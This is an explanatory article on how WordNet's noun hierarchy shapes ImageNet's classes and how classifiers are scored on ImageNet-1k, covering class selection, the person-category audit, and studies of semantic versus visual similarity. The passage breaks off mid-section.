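# WordNet as the class structure of ImageNet, and what it means for evaluating image classifiers

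## What are WordNet and ImageNet, and how is a classifier scored on them?

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted by what they show. Computer vision researchers use it to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that assign each photograph a class from a fixed list. The classes come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building in 1985 for purposes unrelated to images. Most published results refer to ImageNet-1k, a much smaller set of 1,000 classes. The organisers of a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), fixed this set in 2012.

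WordNet arranges its nouns by "is a kind of", so beagle comes under hound and hound under dog. The usual score on ImageNet-1k doesn't use this hierarchy. A classifier gets a point only when its answer matches the recorded label, and all wrong answers count the same, however close they are to that label.

### WordNet

According to Princeton University, the psychologist George Miller started WordNet, and Christiane Fellbaum, who had a Princeton doctorate in linguistics, joined the project in 1987. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes the original idea as an aid for searching a dictionary by concept instead of alphabetically. It grew into a database whose basic unit is a meaning rather than a word.

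Each meaning has its own entry, called a synset (short for "synonym set"), which lists the words that can express it. For example, "board" can mean a piece of lumber or a group of people, so WordNet has one synset containing "board" and "plank" and another containing "board" and "committee". These synonyms are enough for a reader who knows English to tell the two meanings apart. When no suitable synonym exists, a short definition, or gloss, identifies the meaning, as with "board" in the sense of a person's meals, provided regularly for money. WordNet had about 48,800 noun synsets by 1993 and around 80,000 by 2009.

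WordNet orders synsets by linking them. One synset is a hyponym of another if native English speakers accept a sentence of the form "an x is a kind of y". Maple is a hyponym of tree, and tree is a hypernym of maple. The relation is asymmetric. It is also transitive, so if a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, a maple is a plant. The test does not depend on appearance. Miller gives the example of an ornament, which can have any size, shape or composition and is defined by its function of making something else look better.

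Miller and colleagues wanted the nouns to form a graph-theoretical tree, branching from a single stem without loops. That requires every synset to have exactly one hypernym, but Miller (1995) wrote in *WordNet* that there is "usually only one". A piano, for example, needs two because it is both a kind of musical instrument and a kind of furniture. Miller and colleagues knew of such cases and thought them rare. They took the name "tangled hierarchy" for them from earlier work.

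Because some synsets have more than one direct hypernym, the hierarchy is a directed acyclic graph rather than a strict tree. "Directed" means that each link points from the specific concept to the general one, and "acyclic" means that following the links upward never leads back to the starting point. A strict tree is also directed and acyclic, but none of its nodes has two parents. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking*, a 2025 paper, describes the noun meanings of WordNet 3.1 as a directed acyclic graph with a root, and notes that loops appear if one ignores the direction of the links. For example, in *Sample usage for wordnet*, a manual page for the widely used language-processing toolkit NLTK, the synset for dog has two direct hypernyms, canine and domestic animal. Both lead up to animal, so one can go from dog to animal by one route and back down by the other.

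The 1993 description of WordNet divides the nouns into 25 separate hierarchies, with top nodes such as artifact, food and feeling, because Miller and colleagues thought that a node as general as "entity" would carry little meaning. Later versions join nearly all the nouns under a single root, "entity".

The beagle, which is one of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, can serve to trace the whole ascent. ImageNet files it under the identifier n02088364, where "n" stands for noun and the number picks out the synset in WordNet. Its gloss, which the online dictionary Vocabulary.com also prints under *beagle*, is "a small short-legged smooth-coated breed of hound". Hound is accordingly its hypernym. Above hound comes hunting dog, which Cavar (2017) lists among the direct hyponyms of dog. From there the longer route runs:

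beagle → hound → hunting dog → dog → canine → carnivore → placental mammal → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal → organism → living thing → whole → object → physical entity → entity

The shorter route leaves this chain at dog, passes through domestic animal and rejoins it at animal. According to the documentation of Wn, a Python library for wordnets, dog is thirteen steps below entity by way of canine and eight by way of domestic animal. Beagle is three steps below dog, so it is either sixteen or eleven steps below entity. Anyone measuring distances in WordNet first has to decide which route to use.

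Much of the longer route consists of zoological categories. Miller and colleagues noticed the same thing about the Shetland pony, which had eleven levels in their version of WordNet, most of them technical, whereas man-made things sometimes go only six or seven levels deep. The number of steps between two nouns thus depends partly on how much specialist vocabulary English has for the subject.

### ImageNet

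According to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher then at Princeton, became Fellbaum's neighbour in 2007. Li wanted to shift the field's attention from model design to training data, and planned to pair each of WordNet's object categories with about a thousand pictures. Two years later, Deng, Dong and colleagues presented a first instalment in *ImageNet*, with 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets. These covered twelve sub-trees, including mammal, bird, vehicle, furniture and musical instrument.

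Synsets are a more complicated starting point than a list of English words, but they avoid two problems. The first is that one word can have several meanings. Other projects had used something close to a word list, such as the ESP game, an online game of the time in which two players typed words for the same picture and scored when they agreed. If a player types "bank", nobody can tell from the word whether the picture shows a riverside or a financial institution. WordNet gives each of these senses its own synset. The second problem is that several words can name one thing. "Container ship", "containership" and "container vessel" share a synset, so their pictures go into one class instead of three.

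WordNet also supplied a ready-made hierarchy. Players of the ESP game mostly chose words of middling generality, the level at which people name things most easily, so they used "bird" more often than "sparrow" or "vertebrate". Working down WordNet's branches forced Deng and colleagues to look for pictures of specific kinds as well, and their collection included 147 categories of dog. They knew of no other image collection that was nearly as dense. They did not claim that the hierarchy suited pictures in every respect, and the 2009 paper lists how to align the hierarchy in people's minds with a "visual" one among its open problems.

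Deng and colleagues also used WordNet to gather the images. For each synset, they sent its synonyms to several image search engines. Because the engines limited how many results they returned, they also ran queries that added a parent synset's word if it appeared in the synset's gloss. WordNet's gloss for whippet mentions both dog and greyhound, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian using the WordNets in those languages. This yielded over 10,000 candidates per synset on average. Most were unusable, because only around a tenth of image search results at the time were accurate.

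Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, sorted the candidate images. They saw a batch of candidates with the definition of one synset and marked the images that contained such an object. Several workers judged each image, with more votes for harder categories. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat.

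The labels were accurate by the standard that Deng and colleagues set. An independent group checked 80 synsets at every depth of the mammal and vehicle sub-trees and found 99.7% of the images correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar check of 1,500 of the contest's test images, which found five errors and so gave the same percentage. This is reassuring, but the workers judged one synset at a time and were asked only whether the named object was in the picture. The 99.7% figure therefore doesn't show whether another class on the list would have fitted the picture just as well.

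As of August 2014, the full ImageNet collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets, an average of 650 per synset. It never reached the 50 million images its makers had hoped for. For the contest, which began in 2010, the organisers selected 1,000 synsets, none of which lies above another in the hierarchy. The version they settled on in 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels they withhold.

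### From probabilities to a score

A classifier trained on ImageNet-1k does not answer with a word. For each image it computes 1,000 raw scores, one per class, and usually converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score for class k, and the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. The probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of "apple" lowers the total for the other classes. This suits a picture with one right answer better than a picture with two, such as an apple beside a strawberry.

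Top-1 accuracy takes the class with the highest probability and compares it with the recorded label. The score is the share of images on which the two agree. Top-5 accuracy takes the five most probable classes and counts the image as correct if the recorded label is anywhere among them. Russakovsky and colleagues define the matching error rate as follows. Let Cᵢ be the label of image i, let cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ be the five answers, and let d(c, C) be 0 if the two classes are the same and 1 if they differ. Then, over N images,

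error = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

The error for an image is the minimum over the five answers, so a single match makes it zero. Accuracy is 1 minus the error. The *Dataset Card for ImageNet* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, describes a contestant's submission as a text file with one line per test image. Each line lists five class numbers in order of rank, without their probabilities.

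The organisers allowed five answers because each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Marking every object in more than a million images, with 1,000 classes to check, would have cost too much. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a classifier cannot determine which of the two the label names, but it can include both in its five answers.

Top-5 scoring was meant for pictures with several objects, but it also gives credit when a classifier is unsure about a single object. A classifier that cannot tell one hound from another can list five hounds for a picture of one dog and be marked correct if one of them matches the label. The winning entry of 2010 scored 52.9% top-1 and 71.8% top-5.

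Researchers tracked their progress by top-5 error. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won, then to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. The organisers then retired the classification contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which gives these figures, puts a trained human's error on the same task at about 5%.

Flat accuracy is the general name for this kind of scoring, in which a predicted class either matches the single recorded label or doesn't, and all mistakes count equally. Top-1 allows one prediction per image and top-5 allows five, but in both cases the d in the formula has only two values.

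Two classifiers are shown a photograph labelled "beagle". One gives basset a probability of 0.46 and beagle 0.31, while the other gives container ship 0.46 and beagle 0.31. Top-1 scoring counts both as equally wrong, and top-5 scoring counts both as right. But the basset is another hound, with the same parent in WordNet as the beagle, and many people would hesitate between the two in a poor photograph. The lowest ancestor that a container ship and a beagle share in WordNet is "whole", three steps from the top. Two classifiers can each score 80% on the full validation set, with 10,000 mistakes each, even if one confuses only neighbouring breeds and the other mistakes dogs for ships.

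The organisers saw this from the start and for a time also computed an error that grew with the distance between the predicted and correct classes, but they dropped it in 2012. Whether they were right to drop it, and whether the hierarchy should count in the score at all, is a separate question from whether the classes and labels are sound enough for any score to mean what it appears to mean. A graded penalty doesn't correct a wrong label, and even with perfect labels, a score that ignores the hierarchy would still treat the basset and the container ship as equally serious errors.

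## How were the 1,000 classes chosen, and what kind of tree do they form?

ImageNet-1k takes 1,000 synsets from the 21,841 in the full collection, and the organisers used no single principle to choose them. They drew the first list largely at random for the 2010 contest, changed it for a new task in 2011, and changed it for the last time in 2012. The final list has 118 breeds of dog but only one class for domestic horses, the sorrel, which is a reddish-brown horse.

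### Three lists in three years

For the 2010 contest, Russakovsky and colleagues picked synsets at random from those then in ImageNet and removed by hand the ones that seemed too obscure. They can't have been very strict, because they kept pickelhaube (a spiked German helmet) and gyromitra (a genus of fungus), which are still classes today.

No class could be an ancestor of another in WordNet. If dog and beagle were both classes, a picture of a beagle would have two correct answers, and a score based on one label per picture would count one of them as a mistake. A class can have descendants in WordNet, but Russakovsky and colleagues ignored everything below a chosen synset, so they call the result a "trimmed" version of the ImageNet hierarchy. Some classes still overlap, such as sunglass and sunglasses, neither of which is an ancestor of the other.

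In 2011 the organisers added a task in which a program also had to locate the object by drawing a box around it. For this task they replaced 321 of the 1,000 synsets. They removed synsets that were hard to draw a box around, such as "New Zealand beach", and added ones for which ImageNet already had boxes. ImageNet's page on the 2011 list gives the plant sub-tree as another example of unsuitable material, though the organisers kept the daisy synset.

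In 2012 the organizers replaced another 90 synsets with dog breeds, to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. The beagle, which is missing from the 2011 list, was one of the breeds added. ImageNet (2012) also announced a separate task on dogs alone, in which a program received a picture with a box around one dog and had to give a confidence score for each breed.

The 2012 list dropped 90 synsets to make room for the dogs. Forty of them, including raccoon, metronome and hand calculator, had been classes since 2010, and the other 50 had been added in 2011. Three of the 40 were themselves dogs: corgi, greyhound and griffon. The ancestor rule required their removal because the new list included two kinds of corgi (Pembroke and Cardigan), the whippet and the Italian greyhound, and the Brabancon griffon.

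Only 639 synsets appear in all five contests from 2010 to 2014. The winning top-5 errors of 2010 and 2012 were measured on different class lists, and the 2012 list has many more dog classes that look alike. Scores from 2012 onwards are easier to compare because the classes stay the same.

### Pictures for each class

The training pictures come from ImageNet. For validation and testing, Russakovsky and colleagues gathered new pictures from Flickr and other search engines, using the same kinds of query as ImageNet's makers, and split them at random between the two sets. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training pictures and exactly 50 validation pictures.

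The checking also followed ImageNet's method, with workers judging pictures against one synset at a time. The organisers told them to accept a picture even if other things partly hid or surrounded the object. To decide how many votes a synset needed, the organisers first had at least ten workers judge each picture in a small random sample. They used these votes to work out how likely a picture was to be correct for any combination of yes and no votes. They then collected votes on each remaining picture until they reached a set level of confidence.

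The workers' answers may have leaned towards yes, because people asked whether a concept is in a picture tend to agree. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) call this a "positive bias" in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. They add that search engines return the most distinctive pictures of a concept, which makes the class look more uniform than the things it stands for. For example, they found that the pictures for beekeeper mostly show people with bees, although people are still beekeepers when they are at home.

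### The graph above the classes

Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, counted 1,860 nodes and 1,937 edges in the graph formed by the 1,000 classes and all their WordNet ancestors. Each edge is an "is a kind of" link between a synset and its direct hypernym. The other 860 nodes are the more general concepts above the classes.

The two numbers show how far this graph is from being a strict tree. A tree of 1,860 nodes would have 1,859 edges, one for each node except the root. The graph has 78 more than that:

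1,937 − (1,860 − 1) = 78

Each surplus edge gives some node an additional parent, so at most 78 nodes, about 4% of the total, can have more than one parent. The number is smaller if some have three. A page by Inria, the French computer science institute, reports up to three parents per node for the 2010 classes.

These nodes make up only four per cent of the total, but their position matters. Dog is one of them, and its additional link gives all 118 breeds a second route to the root.

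Many methods of measuring distance need a tree, so researchers remove the surplus links. Hilfiker and colleagues follow earlier work in keeping the longest path from each class to the root or, if two paths are equally long, the one that adds fewer new nodes. For the beagle, this keeps the longer route, through canine. The rule removes 44 general concepts that lay only on discarded paths, which leaves a tree of 1,816 nodes. An equally simple rule that kept the shortest paths would produce a different tree, with different distances between the same classes.

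The tree also branches little. Its 816 general nodes have 1,815 children, or about 2.2 each, and some have only one. Every chordate among the 1,000 classes is a vertebrate, so the node "chordate" has "vertebrate" as its only child. This adds a step to the path from any bird, fish or dog up to "animal" but doesn't separate any class from another. WordNet needs the node to group vertebrates with sea squirts, which ImageNet-1k leaves out.

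The classes are the end points of this tree only because the organisers ignored the WordNet categories below them. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, looked up each class in the full WordNet and found that 650 have no children and 350 do. Of the 350, 127 have one child, 166 have two to four, and 57 have five or more. One child of balloon, for example, is hot-air balloon, and most of the pictures in the balloon class show hot-air balloons. A class name can thus be more general than the pictures in the class, and Ge and colleagues note that the names differ a good deal in how specific they are.

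### What the list contains

Software usually numbers the classes from 0 to 999 in the order of their WordNet identifiers, which keeps related classes together. This makes them easy to count by subject in the *IMAGENET 1000 Class List* from the documentation of WekaDeeplearning4j, a machine-learning toolkit. The last column multiplies each count by the 50 validation pictures per class.

| Group | Classes | Examples | Validation pictures |
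|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 118 | beagle, Norwich terrier | 5,900 |
| Other animals | 280 | goldfish, macaw, sorrel | 14,000 |
| Artefacts | 518 | folding chair, church, hammer | 25,900 |
| Signs and printed or online matter | 6 | street sign, comic book, web site | 300 |
| Food and drink | 48 | strawberry, pizza, espresso | 2,400 |
| Landscape features, and bubble | 11 | volcano, seashore | 550 |
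| People | 3 | baseball player, bridegroom, scuba diver | 150 |
| Plants and fungi | 15 | daisy, acorn, bolete | 750 |
| Toilet tissue | 1 | | 50 |

The 280 other animals include 59 birds, 27 insects, 20 primates, 17 snakes and five domestic cats. The landscape group holds most of the outdoor scenes, but the artefacts include other scenes, such as library, restaurant and barbershop.

Some of the groupings look odd because they follow the meanings in WordNet. Toilet tissue is on its own at the end because WordNet treats it as a kind of paper, and so as a material, while paper towel is among the artefacts. "Plate" is in the food group because the organisers selected the synset for a main course served on a plate. "Crane" names two classes, a bird and a machine.

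The 1,000 classes include 118 breeds of dog, from Chihuahua at number 151 to Mexican hairless at number 268, though Russakovsky and colleagues write that the contest has 120. The dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog come a little later, after the wolves and the coyote. WordNet puts these three under wild dog, a branch of canine separate from dog, and including them would bring the count to 121. The figure of 120 probably comes from the separate dog task of 2012, whose classes seem to have included the three wild species but not the dalmatian (118 + 3 − 1 = 120).

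Because every class has the same number of validation pictures, these counts are also the weights in the overall score. Dog breeds make up 11.8% of it, and the sorrel, the only horse class, makes up 0.1%. A classifier that recognised every dog as a dog but always named the wrong breed would lose nearly 12 points of top-1 accuracy, while one that failed on every horse would lose a tenth of a point. These weights follow from the random draw and from the organisers' interest, in 2012, in a hard test of fine distinctions, not from a judgement that dogs are more than a hundred times as important as horses.

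### Depth, fineness and the basic level

The number of steps from the root doesn't show how specific a class is. Beagle is ten steps below animal by the longer route. *Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay by Crawford and Paglen on the politics of image collections, gives the route from chair up to artifact as chair, seat, furniture, furnishing, artifact. Folding chair, which is one of the 1,000 classes, is one step below chair, so it is five steps below artifact. Yet a folding chair is to a chair roughly what a beagle is to a dog. Beagle is twice as deep only because of the zoological terms between dog and animal.

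Food classes are shallow too. According to Ge and colleagues, the strawberry is seven steps below "physical entity", through berry, edible fruit, produce, food, solid and matter. The beagle is fifteen steps below it.

The classes also differ in how much variety each covers. The Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier are separate classes, though they differ mainly in how they carry their ears. The poodle has three classes (toy, miniature and standard), as does the schnauzer. These differ mainly in size, which is hard to judge in a photograph with nothing beside the dog. By contrast, "church" is a single class for everything from a village chapel to a cathedral, and "restaurant", "mask" and "hammer" are just as broad. Mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier counts as one error, the same as mistaking a church for a hammer.

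Psychology offers a better guide to specificity than the number of steps. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch argued that people have a preferred level for naming things, which she called the basic level. Most people who see a rocking chair say "chair" first, not "furniture" or "rocking chair". Rosch's explanation was that chairs have similar shapes and people use them with similar movements. Pieces of furniture have far less in common, so "furniture" conveys little, while "rocking chair" adds only a few details to what "chair" already conveys.

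By this standard, ImageNet-1k mixes levels. Hammer, banana and umbrella are at the basic level, while rocking chair, grand piano and all the dog breeds, such as golden retriever, are below it. Most people who see a picture of a beagle think first of the word "dog", but "dog" is not one of the 1,000 classes, because the ancestor rule excludes it if even one breed is on the list. A classifier therefore has to give the everyday name of some objects and an enthusiast's name of others, and flat accuracy counts both kinds of answer in the same way.

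The organisers used the basic level when they added object detection to the contest in 2013. In this task, a program has to find every instance of 200 kinds of object in a picture. They wanted classes that people could easily identify and label, so they started from the 1,000 and dropped those whose objects filled more than half of the picture on average, such as T-shirt and manhole cover. Next they removed others that seemed unsuitable, including hay and poncho. They then merged the remaining 494 classes into mostly basic-level ones, so that all the birds became "bird" and all the breeds "dog". They reasoned that a second program could work out the breed later if somebody needed it. They kept the finer list for classification, and that list became the standard benchmark.

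### The person sub-tree

WordNet's noun hierarchy includes synsets for people, and the makers of ImageNet collected pictures for them as they did for dogs and chairs. The full collection has 2,832 synsets under person, which make up 13% of all its synsets and hold about 8.3% of its images. A random draw of 1,000 synsets would be expected to contain around 130 of them, but ImageNet-1k has three. Crawford and Paglen write that the contest's classes did not include people at all. This is a small mistake, but the benchmark does avoid almost all of the part of WordNet that works worst with pictures.

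The full collection included racist and sexist insults as class names, and ordinary pictures of strangers with labels that no picture could support. A woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled a "snob", and a child in sunglasses a "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". *ImageNet Roulette*, an online program trained only on the person categories, was made to show what a program learns from such data. Visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see which label it gave them.

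Crawford and Paglen object to more than the insulting labels. They argue that a picture doesn't determine its own label, and that sorting people into kinds by their appearance is a political act even when the labels are polite. On this view, deleting the worst labels doesn't solve the main problem.

Yang and colleagues, including several of ImageNet's creators, audited the sub-tree in two stages. In the first, twelve graduate students marked each synset as unsafe if its name was offensive in itself, or if it could offend when applied to the wrong person, as with religion or sexual orientation. They marked 1,593 of the 2,832 synsets, and these contained 600,040 images. The ImageNet team had already removed synsets in 2009 if their WordNet gloss contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but WordNet does not label every insult this way.

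In the second stage, online workers rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 synsets brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The median rating was 2.60. Only 158 synsets scored 4 or more, among them rock star (4.86) and skier (4.50), while hobbyist scored 1.20. Yang and colleagues advised against training on the other 1,081, which had 443,547 images.

These ratings are only a rough guide to what a camera can record. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0, presumably because people with a daughter thought of her, although nothing in a photograph of a woman or girl marks her as one. Unfamiliar words got low scores regardless of their meaning: "cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. Yang and colleagues also point out that "safe" describes the word alone, and does not mean that it is possible, useful or ethical to guess from somebody's appearance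 whether the word applies to them.

Many synsets that nobody can picture passed the original check because workers were asked whether each picture matched a definition, not whether the definition described something visible. For example, a search for "Bahamian" will return people in traditional costume, and a worker who has to say whether such a picture shows a Bahamian has good reason to say yes. The class then consists of pictures of people in costume.

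Accuracy doesn't reliably reveal this problem either. Yang and colleagues trained a standard neural network on 143 of the safe synsets, using 700 training pictures for each, and compared its accuracy with the ratings. It reached 63.8% on the synsets that people found easy to picture and 53.0% on the others, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.23). "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, had a low rating of 2.5, yet the network was right 89% of the time. Many of the pictures showed ancient objects instead of people, and these were easy to distinguish from everything else. "Bridegroom" had a perfect rating but an accuracy of only 40%, mainly because WordNet has two synsets for it, one for a man who has recently married and one for a man at his own wedding. So a class can score high because its pictures were badly collected, or low because it differs from another class in a way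 that no picture shows. Both can happen outside the person sub-tree too, though this experiment doesn't show how often.

The ImageNet team announced its plan to remove the unsafe synsets in September 2019. In a statement printed by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed this as a first step but doubted that a technical correction would resolve the deeper issues. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reports that the official 2021 release has 19,167 synsets, down from 21,841. The difference of 2,674 is exactly the number of person synsets outside the final 158. The team therefore went beyond its plan and deleted the synsets that were hard to picture as well as the unsafe ones, along with about 1.04 million images.

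Few developers seem to have switched to the 2021 version. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models in a large public library of image classifiers and found that 24 were trained on the 2011 version of the full collection, which the ImageNet website no longer offers. One was trained on the 2021 version, although 20 of the 65 models were newer than that release.

The audit did not change the classes of ImageNet-1k. A 2022 revision obscured faces, because people often appear in pictures labeled as something else, such as a musical instrument or a dog. The team found at least one face in 17% of the contest's images, and classifiers were only slightly less accurate on the published version with obscured faces. That version keeps the 1,000 classes from 2012.

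## Do classes that are close in WordNet look alike?

If a classifier calls a beagle a basset, a score based on the WordNet hierarchy counts this as a small mistake, which seems fair because the two dogs look alike. Other neighbours in WordNet need not look alike, because Miller and colleagues linked synsets by what English speakers accept as "a kind of". Since 2010, researchers have compared closeness in WordNet with visual similarity for many pairs of classes. They found that broad groups such as animals and artefacts differ in appearance, but that the match with WordNet is much weaker for individual pairs.

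### Measuring closeness in WordNet

The simplest measure counts the links on the shortest path between two synsets. If d is that number, a common way to turn it into a similarity is

similarity(x, y) = 1 / (1 + d(x, y))

Beagle and basset are two links apart, through hound, so their similarity is 1/3. Beagle and container ship are 17 links apart, so their similarity is 1/18, or about 0.06. The path between them goes eight links up from beagle to "whole", by the shorter route through domestic animal, and then nine links down to container ship.

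Path length gives every link the same weight. The Wu-Palmer measure, which *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) uses alongside path length to study networks' confusions, also takes depth into account. If L is the lowest common ancestor of x and y, and depth is the number of steps below the root, then

similarity(x, y) = 2 · depth(L) / (depth(x) + depth(y))

Along the longer route, beagle and basset score 30/32, or 0.94, and beagle and container ship score 6/28, or 0.21. For two classes at depth k with the same parent, the formula reduces to (k − 1)/k. A folding chair and a rocking chair therefore count as slightly less similar than two hounds, only because WordNet has more levels above the hounds.

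Information-content measures avoid counting steps. They look at how much material falls under each concept. Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, used one by Jiang and Conrath. If p(S) is the share of all ImageNet images that fall under synset S, the distance between S and T is

D(S, T) = 2 · log p(L) − log p(S) − log p(T)

The distance is large when the common ancestor covers many more images than S and T do. Carnivore and primate are 3.87 apart, while carnivore and fish are 9.04 apart. The step from vertebrate to chordate adds almost nothing to the distance, because nearly all chordates in ImageNet are vertebrates. The drawback is that the distances change if somebody collects more pictures of one branch.

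In practice, the choice among such measures matters less than one might expect. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, compared five of them, including path length and a version of Jiang and Conrath's distance that counts descendants instead of images. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.89, where 1 means that two measures put all pairs of classes in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Some agreement was inevitable because all five measures use the same hierarchy.

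### Measuring likeness between pictures

Likeness to the eye is harder to define. One can compare two pictures pixel by pixel, but then shifting a picture sideways by a single pixel makes it differ from itself. Most researchers first convert each picture into a list of features. A well-known method from before neural networks, GIST, divides the picture into a grid of four by four cells and records how strongly edges run in each direction in each cell, at several scales. This gives 960 numbers per picture. Deselaers and Ferrari measured the visual distance between two classes as

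V(S, T) = (1/|T|) · Σ D(μ, I), summed over all images I in T

Here μ is the average GIST description of the images in S, |T| is the number of images in T, and D is the squared distance between two descriptions.

Another approach is to train a classifier and see which classes it mixes up. Let M(i, j) be the number of pictures of class i that the classifier assigns to class j. Mistakes often run more in one direction than in the other, so Brust and Denzler took the average of the two:

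C(i, j) = (M(i, j) + M(j, i)) / 2

Confusion between classes is the measure closest to what a benchmark records. But it depends on the classifier, and a good classifier makes so few mistakes that most pairs score zero.

Brust and Denzler also compared five visual measures with each other: two measures of pixel difference, an index of structural similarity, GIST and classifier confusion. Their correlations averaged only 0.17. A weak link between WordNet and appearance may therefore be due as much to the choice of visual measure as to WordNet.

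### Averages over thousands of classes

Deselaers and Ferrari used an early release of ImageNet with 14,791 categories and about 9.35 million images. They first checked whether more specific categories look more uniform. The average squared distance of a picture from its category's mean fell from 0.25 at depth 3 in the hierarchy to 0.20 at depth 12. When they cropped the pictures to the object, it fell more, from 0.27 to 0.18.

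Deselaers and Ferrari then compared visual distance with Jiang and Conrath's semantic distance for all pairs of categories in which neither was an ancestor of the other. On average, the further apart two categories were in WordNet, the less alike their pictures were. With cropped objects, visual distance rose steeply at first and levelled off beyond a semantic distance of about 20, where a pair is typically an animal and a man-made object. With whole pictures, it kept rising, which they attributed to the background, since animals and man-made objects appear in very different surroundings.

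So beyond some point, being further apart in WordNet doesn't make two objects look less alike. A score that keeps raising the penalty near the top of the hierarchy needs a justification other than appearance. The curves are also averages over many pairs, so there can be plenty of exceptions even where the average rises.

Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), a team that included several of ImageNet's makers, studied classification difficulty instead. In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, they trained classifiers on sets of classes that were more or less closely packed in WordNet: 134 fungi, 183 hoofed animals, 262 vehicles, and sets of 200 classes drawn at random. They measured the distance between two classes by the height of their lowest common ancestor, which is the length of the longest path from that ancestor down to a class with nothing below it. They averaged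 this distance over all pairs in a set to measure how closely packed the set was.

The more closely packed sets were harder. Accuracy on the random sets was more than three times as high as on the fungi, and the order of difficulty was the same for all four classification methods. This is good evidence that WordNet neighbours tend to look alike, because the fungi set had fewer classes, which usually makes classification easier. But the evidence comes from only a handful of sets and from methods that predate the neural networks that became dominant in 2012. The best of these methods classified 6.4% of images correctly across all 10,184 categories.

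Deng and colleagues also give a case where their distance goes wrong. WordNet has separate synsets for tuna as a fish and tuna as food, and they are far apart in the hierarchy because one is under fish and the other under food.

### Blocks in the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class, and each cell counts how often a classifier predicted the column's class for images of the row's class. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Deng and colleagues made such a matrix for 7,404 classes, none of which had descendants in the set, and ordered the classes by going through WordNet branch by branch. If WordNet's structure were unrelated to appearance, the mistakes would be scattered across the whole matrix.

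The classifier's confusions gathered in square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix. The two largest blocks corresponded roughly to animals and artefacts, with smaller blocks inside them. The classifier could easily tell a German shepherd from most other classes, such as dishrag, but had trouble with a few relatives, such as the husky. The researchers called the match with WordNet "by no means exact". Faint stripes ran across the matrix where the classifier confused classes from distant branches.

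Neural networks show the same pattern on ImageNet-1k. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, examined several networks' mistakes on the validation set. When they sorted the classes by similarity, more than 98% of the mistakes fell within two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artefacts. Sorting the classes by WordNet gave the same grouping. If the mistakes were random, two blocks of about equal size would contain only around half of them. However, this result mostly concerns the coarsest division. A network can tell dogs from ships even if its confusions among dog classes don't follow WordNet's groupings.

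These networks were trained on images and class labels, with no information about how the hierarchy related the classes, so the blocks must come from the images. When Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet, the main blocks were already visible after one pass through the training set.

Large groups are easier to guess than single classes, which could make a network's early progress on them look better than it is. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) controlled for this by comparing WordNet groups with random groups of the same sizes. After correction for guessing, progress on the random groups followed progress on the individual classes, but the networks came close to their final accuracy on the WordNet groups much sooner. The members of a WordNet group must therefore share something visible that the members of a random group don't.

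The features that classes share vary from group to group. Alsallakh and colleagues looked for neurons (single units of the network) that responded to most classes in a group and to few outside it. For birds, mammals and insects, they found neurons that responded to shape and pose. The neurons for fishes and geological formations also responded to the background. They found neurons for wheeled vehicles in the later layers, although some of these also responded strongly to mammals, which tend to stand in a similar pose. For the group that WordNet calls devices, no neuron stood out, so the network seems to have learned each device separately.

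The network relied on colour to recognise food. When Alsallakh and colleagues turned the validation pictures grey, precision for the fruit group (the share of pictures classified as fruit that really were fruit) fell by 60 points, compared with 3 for wheeled vehicles. In the grey pictures, the network misclassified food as tableware, cookware, fungi and fish. Classes in a WordNet group can therefore look alike because of a single property that a change of lighting or a different camera could remove.

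They also found mistakes that you would not expect from the hierarchy. "Fruit" and "edible fruit" are on different branches, because one is a part of a plant and the other a kind of food, yet the network often confused members of the two groups. Some classes with practically the same meaning, such as bassinet and cradle, are also on separate branches. A score based on distance would count these confusions as serious errors, though a person could easily make them.

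### Single pairs of classes

Brust and Denzler tested the link between semantic and visual similarity on every pair of classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They didn't use ImageNet because the computation would have taken too long. They matched each class to its synset, averaged their five semantic measures into one and their five visual measures into another, and compared how the two averages ranked the pairs.

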